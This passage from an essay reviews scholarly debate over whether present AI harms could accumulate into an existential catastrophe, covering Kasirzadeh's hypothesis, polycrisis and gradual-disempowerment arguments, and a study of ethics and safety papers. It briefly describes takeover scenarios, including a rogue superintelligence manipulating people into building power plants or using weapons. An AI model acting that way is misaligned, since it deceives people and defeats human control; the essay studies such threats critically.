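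They trace several such paths from AI. Algorithms that spread falsehoods about vaccines make a pandemic harder to contain. An AI arms race between nuclear powers makes a first strike more likely and gives developers a reason to neglect safety on the way to AGI. Polarisation, which recommender systems may increase, makes it harder for legislatures to deal with any serious threat. AI hardly changes the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, except through this damage to politics.

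This claim is the easiest to defend because it requires no collapse of society and no critical threshold. But a recession or a corrupt election could also count as an existential risk factor, so the label means little without some idea of how much the probability of existential catastrophe rises. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate this, and they largely set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risks.

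Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a stronger claim. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the argument that AI could cause one has three parts:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- INTERACTION: together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
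- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage will be great enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales is most useful on how harms interact. Some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. Inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. A series of emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix problems outside them, and disinformation makes it hard to agree on what the problems are. In the toy example, a harm of this sort might cut repair from 5 points a year to 3. The society would then become vulnerable after six years instead of ten, even though the harm removed no resilience directly.

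Bales assumes that AI will become far more capable and widespread, but that many people and institutions will continue to share power, change will be slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI agent will pursue a goal as insatiably as the paperclip maximiser. These assumptions describe the starting point and may stop holding as a catastrophe unfolds. For example, a few governments or companies might gain permanent control, or competition might push people to hand nearly every important decision to AI systems. He adds that an AI takeover would be easier in a society already in disarray, which makes the harms that ethics scholars study relevant even to the scenario that safety researchers fear most.

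He argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail without predicting that it will. He chooses to focus on scenarios in which AI's harms outweigh its benefits, but acknowledges that harms can also interact to our advantage, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms. He therefore gives reasons to take INTERACTION seriously but leaves open which effects would dominate in practice.

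In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an existential catastrophe that could happen without any sort of collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that depend on oil revenue. Organisations that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that do not.

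The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that distributes AI profits to everyone protects people's incomes, but it also gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy in a fast-growing economy but gradually lose their influence over it. They argue that if this loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer direct its own future.

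This scenario differs from Kasirzadeh's hypothesis because a society that no longer needed people might be extremely resilient, and its stability would make the situation harder to reverse. In the toy example, resilience could stay at 100 throughout, so tracking it might not reveal the danger. The scenario also depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, so it is less closely connected to present harms than the work of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen.

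### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and built new ones. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation. She cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

Her reply gives a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but no reason to expect it to be permanent, and a collapse is existential only if humanity can never recover. Covid-19, for example, reached nearly every country within months, but the world's economy then recovered.

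Kasirzadeh could have argued that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to help with rebuilding. This would slow recovery, but the survivors would still have books, tools and as many centuries as they needed. For the collapse to be existential, something would have to prevent recovery permanently, such as a war that left much of the planet uninhabitable or a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. The MISTER scenario does end in widening wars, but if nuclear weapons did the irreversible damage, AI would be closer to a risk factor, and the scenario would support Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's more modest claim. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with recovery extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a serious possibility, which falls short of the outcome she set out to explain.

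She briefly mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which does not require the damage to be permanent. This version is much easier to believe, and a collapse that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing whether or not humanity later recovered. But if she defended only this version, she would no longer be showing that present harms can cause an *existential* catastrophe, which is what would connect them to the main concern of many safety researchers.

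### Resistance and reform

The toy example assumes that people keep repairing the damage at the same rate however bad things become. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that societies are so passive, and criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Yet people threatened by a new technology often organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in recent years unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI.

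This is too strong as a description of Kasirzadeh's whole paper. The accumulative path in her diagram is a zigzag, which she says represents local recoveries within a general trend towards fragility. She also asks how researchers could detect when negative feedback, which counteracts change, can no longer contain the process. Her discussion of surveillance also includes resistance, though there it only prompts governments to watch people more closely.

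The objection does apply to the MISTER scenario. The basic income is almost the only reform Kasirzadeh mentions there, and it fails. No court blocks the surveillance, and no election or strike changes how companies use AI. The local recoveries she describes do not make up for this omission, because they interrupt the decline without changing its direction.

The outcome of the toy example depends heavily on whether people respond to visible damage. Suppose repair rises by one point a year for every five points of resilience lost, while harms still remove 8 points a year. Resilience then falls more and more slowly and levels off near 85, where repair also reaches 8 points a year. A shock of 30 points would take resilience to about 55, repair would rise to about 14 points a year, and the society would recover.

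The main empirical question for the accumulative argument is thus whether repair speeds up or slows down as conditions worsen. Bales gives reasons to expect it to slow down, since exhausted institutions and a confused public respond badly. Jedlička gives reasons to expect a stronger response, but does not promise a good outcome. The machine-breakers' direct influence was often short-lived, conflict over AI could become violent, and societies may have corrected themselves in the past partly by luck. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an AI-assisted police force could also suppress protest more effectively than any before it.

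Jedlička also points out that AI will probably spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union's worker protections, for example, may help it absorb job losses. If so, some regions would be in better condition than others when a shock arrived, and they could help the rest rebuild. This makes a permanent worldwide collapse less likely, even if several countries suffered the kind of decline that Kasirzadeh describes.

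### The missing thresholds

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track how so many small disruptions combine. She answers that complexity is an advantage, since the world is complex and researchers can use the model to decide what to monitor. She says that evaluating the critical thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper, but she suggests setting them using expert judgement, historical precedent and regular monitoring. She also hopes that researchers will use computer simulations to test the hypothesis further.

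Until someone does this work, the hypothesis is hard to test. The collapse point of 40 in the toy example is an assumption. Nobody knows where the real one is, or whether there is only one, and we would expect a year without a collapse in both a sturdy society and one approaching its limit. Kasirzadeh writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but she assigns no probability to either, and two hypotheses can be equally plausible because both are unlikely.

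Her governance proposals do not depend on the answer. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI systems and a network of bodies that monitor AI's effects in particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A health regulator in such a network might notice that hospitals had come to rely on the same fragile software as the power companies. That would be worth knowing even if civilisation were in no danger. Records of how quickly institutions recover when such software fails would also begin to show whether repair is keeping up with harm.

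## Do ethics scholars accept the link?

Kasirzadeh's argument can bring the two communities together only if ethics scholars treat the harms they study as contributions to an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers have taken up her distinction. Other scholars want to combine the two communities' work for different reasons. Several well-known critics of AI object to measuring present harms by the danger they pose to humanity.

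### Survival stories and slow collapse

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk from AI by assuming that powerful systems will destroy humanity and then asking what could save us. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research. In the other two, powerful systems have goals compatible with our survival, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each story had a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%.

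Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used Kasirzadeh's distinction to challenge this model in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). In the model, a technical plateau ends the danger, but if the risk accumulates, fairly weak AI could still leave a society fragile once its government, armed forces and economy all depended on it. She compares this to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. For decades banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter regulation, and the system as a whole became fragile.

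Vredenburgh doubts, for the same reason, that an accident would save us from this kind of risk. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on AI. But a system that absorbs every shock until it nears its tipping point may give no such warning. Vredenburgh therefore recommends something like the stress tests central banks use to find out how a sudden shock would affect a bank, though she acknowledges that researchers still have to develop such tests for social systems.

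She also argues that accumulative risk makes it hard to apply the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator refuses anything that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of collapse. Companies propose 500 uses of AI, each adding 1 in 100,000. The regulator approves them all one by one, although together they add about 1 in 200. It would have refused them as a single policy, and the principle does not specify whether to judge them separately or together.

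Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already allows for accumulative risk because it covers very long periods. If relatively weak AI drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they would say that AI had been powerful enough to destroy us and that there had never been a technical plateau. This preserves the model but makes a plateau much harder to recognise, because we would have to know how widely people used AI systems and how well institutions were coping, as well as what the systems could do.

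They agree with Vredenburgh about the politics of precaution, but argue that an ideal decision-maker would impose a ban at some point, because each year of development makes AI harder to remove and the total risk eventually becomes unacceptable. They concede that it may be hard in practice to tell when that point has come, which was a large part of her worry.

Both sides of this exchange treat accumulative risk as a real possibility, but the exchange is weaker evidence about AI ethics as a field. Vredenburgh has written elsewhere about people's right to an explanation of decisions algorithms make about them, but here she comments on a theory of existential risk, and her main example is banking. She does not argue that discrimination or exploited labour could end civilisation.

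Others also use the word "accumulative" without the claim that Kasirzadeh attached to it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, by the computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), cites her work but is mostly about how repeated chatbot use affects people. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A safety test that examines one answer at a time would miss this.

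Li and his co-authors call such harms "another type of AI risk" that deserves attention alongside existential threats, and they explicitly avoid assuming that the two are equally severe. They say only that accumulated effects "may contribute to a later catastrophe". Kasirzadeh treats accumulative risk as a kind of existential risk, whereas Li and colleagues mostly contrast the two. Their caution fits the evidence they cite. In one study, using a flattering AI for three weeks affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with real-world social interactions. In a four-week experiment, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured.

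### Working together for other reasons

In July 2023, weeks after replying to the extinction statement, Lazar published an editorial in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. Companies and governments were thus already setting priorities for the field, and the title is a question about whose terms they were using.

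Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a *sociotechnical approach*, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. For example, engineers can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but their company may weaken the safeguard to keep up with a competitor. Engineers can also make face-recognition software more accurate, but they cannot make a police officer check a match before arresting someone. Technical work alone is insufficient in both cases, whether or not wrongful arrests could contribute to the collapse of society.

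Lazar later organised meetings between the communities. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 between safety researchers and researchers who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the workshop, Lazar concluded that the best hope for setting goals such as safety was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

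Another reason to work together is that the same remedy may help with both kinds of danger. In the Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to kill everyone because people would have several opportunities to stop it. For example, it might try to manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons on its behalf. To prepare for this, they recommend using public education and better software to fight the manipulation that human scammers already carry out with AI, much as we fight phishing. They conclude that dealing with probable harms like these may also prevent human extinction.

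This is a claim about remedies and does not require the harms to accumulate. The essay even seems to doubt that they would. In its words, breakdowns in the social fabric and democracy "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". Someone who accepts its argument could therefore support much of what Kasirzadeh recommends while rejecting her reason for it. The argument has a gap, however, since a defence that works against human scammers might fail against a far more capable system.

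### The dispute over the word "safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend calling both communities' work AI safety. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Work on bias and privacy would therefore count just as much as work on catastrophes.

They point out that the same cause can produce both sorts of harm. For example, language models can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers trained them on. They also suggest that some catastrophes, such as permanent political disempowerment, are scaled-up versions of harms that researchers already study. They cite Kasirzadeh in a footnote here, but their argument does not depend on her hypothesis. They conclude, among other things, that AI companies should not have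 separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and that both kinds of research should appear at the same conferences.

One worry is that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect that it would not. But a funder who followed their advice would still have to compare a thousand wrongful arrests with a slight change in the chance of extinction, which is what the communities already disagreed about.

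Their definition also excludes part of AI ethics. They acknowledge that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally about reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people AI has already harmed. It would be valuable for Porcha Woodruff to hold the police to account for her arrest, even if doing so prevented no other arrest.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported for Semafor that some people in AI safety opposed the wider definition because they feared it would dilute their cause. Yudkowsky wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems grant loans fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked people to just name the problem they meant, such as deepfakes. Another worry was that if "safety" included content moderation and diversity, conservatives might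 dismiss it as "woke AI", and safety work on bioweapons could suffer as a result.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who study AI bias were "very scornful" of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening the term "safety" to sabotage efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence for this motive. Nelson said instead that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow the definition. Kasirzadeh also favours a broad definition. She warns in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow one sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's brittle systems and may make lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

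Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objects from the other direction in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, fearing that the word "safety" will damage the campaign against present harms. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. When the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, it spoke of a right to safety from "lawless" violence. In Murakawa's account, this made "lawful" violence seem legitimate, and reformers modernised the police bureaucracy instead of challenging what the police did.

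Chen thinks "safe AI" could similarly leave activists arguing about audits and reporting requirements, when they had set out to challenge surveillance and the declining power of workers. His worry also applies to the accumulative argument, although he wrote before Kasirzadeh proposed it. Her network of monitoring bodies could record how far surveillance weakens public trust without giving anyone the power to forbid surveillance. An audit can still lead a city to stop using faulty software, but Chen is right that regulators who check only that a system is safe may never consider whether it should exist.

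### Must a harm be existential to matter?

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, has asked why a harm must be called existential to matter. Her question challenges Kasirzadeh more deeply than the doubts about thresholds and recovery do, because it would remain even if researchers settled those doubts in Kasirzadeh's favour.

The accumulative argument gives people who fear an existential catastrophe a reason to care about present harms, because those harms might lead to one. But a wrongful arrest matters mainly because of what it does to the person arrested. If researchers discovered that societies repair the damage from AI faster than it builds up, the accumulative argument would give no reason to prevent the next wrongful arrest, even though that arrest would be just as bad.

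The argument also gives more weight to harms that weaken whole systems, so the MISTER scenario does not include the exploitation of data workers. People with little power, whom AI ethics most aims to protect, can suffer badly without disturbing the institutions that everyone else relies on.

Kasirzadeh could reply that she is only adding a reason to address present harms. Surveillance can be unjust and also make a society more fragile, and pointing out the fragility does not deny the injustice. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a foundation that began to fund ethics research because of the link would have good reason to choose projects on cyberattacks and disinformation, and researchers who study data labour might gain nothing.

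Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the language of existential risk altogether in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The accumulative argument is unlikely to persuade them, because they would have to defend their concerns in terms they regard as hype.

Joy Buolamwini, who tested the face-classification software with Gebru, uses the language of existential risk but changes its meaning, as Whittaker did in her answer to Hinton. The "x-risk" that worries her is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She has also said that AI could "kill us slowly". According to the notes to a podcast interview with her, *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*, she means long-term, systemic harm that limits people's opportunities and reinforces inequality without a single dramatic event.

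This sounds much like accumulative risk, since Buolamwini and Kasirzadeh both describe damage that builds up over time, but Buolamwini's claim needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. A society could deny the same people jobs and housing for centuries and remain stable. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, this would not be a catastrophe for humanity, but the people shut out would already have suffered the harm Buolamwini has in mind. Her remark is therefore poor evidence that she accepts the link.

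### Evidence from 3,555 papers

These scholars may not be typical of their field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how the two research literatures treat each other. They collected all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018, along with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and *integration* measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting 3 and 4 as high, they sorted the papers into four modes:

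- *Disengagement*: both scores are low.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence*: integration is high but engagement is low, so the paper puts the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements.
- *Radical confrontation*: engagement is high but integration is low, as when a paper rejects the other field's whole way of framing the problem.
- *Critical bridging*: both scores are high, and the paper joins ethics and safety concerns while stating openly where they conflict.

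They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 were coexisting, 59 bridging and 32 confrontational. The two fields differed:

| Mode | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The figure of 95.4% is less alarming than it looks because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores cannot distinguish refusal to engage from ordinary specialisation. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but someone who writes about fairness in lending has no particular reason to mention superintelligence.

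Safety papers were almost twice as likely as ethics papers to bridge, mostly because they mention the other field more often. About 40% of them refer to AI ethics, while only 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Among papers that mention the other field, bridging is about equally common, at 4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety, but confrontation is more common in ethics, at 5.5% compared with 0.9%. In one confrontational ethics paper from 2022, Raji and colleagues argued that fears of losing control of AI assume that the systems work, which deployed systems often do not. Even so, only 26 ethics papers in more than seven years were confrontational, so confrontation is rarer in the field's papers than the public quarrel suggests.

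Scholars can also do critical bridging without accepting accumulative risk. Nearly a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, including whose values an AI system should follow, and that work doesn't require any view about the collapse of civilisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest studying how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other. Some methods of reducing toxic speech, for example, have made language models more biased against marginalised groups. Researchers from both fields could measure the two effects and ask who is harmed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise frameworks that connect present bias to a future loss of control, building on Kasirzadeh's earlier work, only as an open question.

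The study has other limits. The two authors checked 272 of the language model's classifications, including only 100 papers it had labelled disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own judgement where those reasons convinced them, so the later figures are not fully independent. The study covers papers only up to July 2025, and *Philosophical Studies* published Kasirzadeh's article that same year, so ethics scholars had little time to respond to it. Kasirzadeh also has a stake in the result because she proposed the link and advocates bridging, although she and Gyevnár have published their data for others to check.

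Counting papers cannot show how many ethics scholars believe that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. That would take a survey of a representative sample, preferably with separate questions about whether this could happen and whether the possibility is a good reason to study those harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have begun to study the AI safety community but that there is little comparable research on the AI ethics community.
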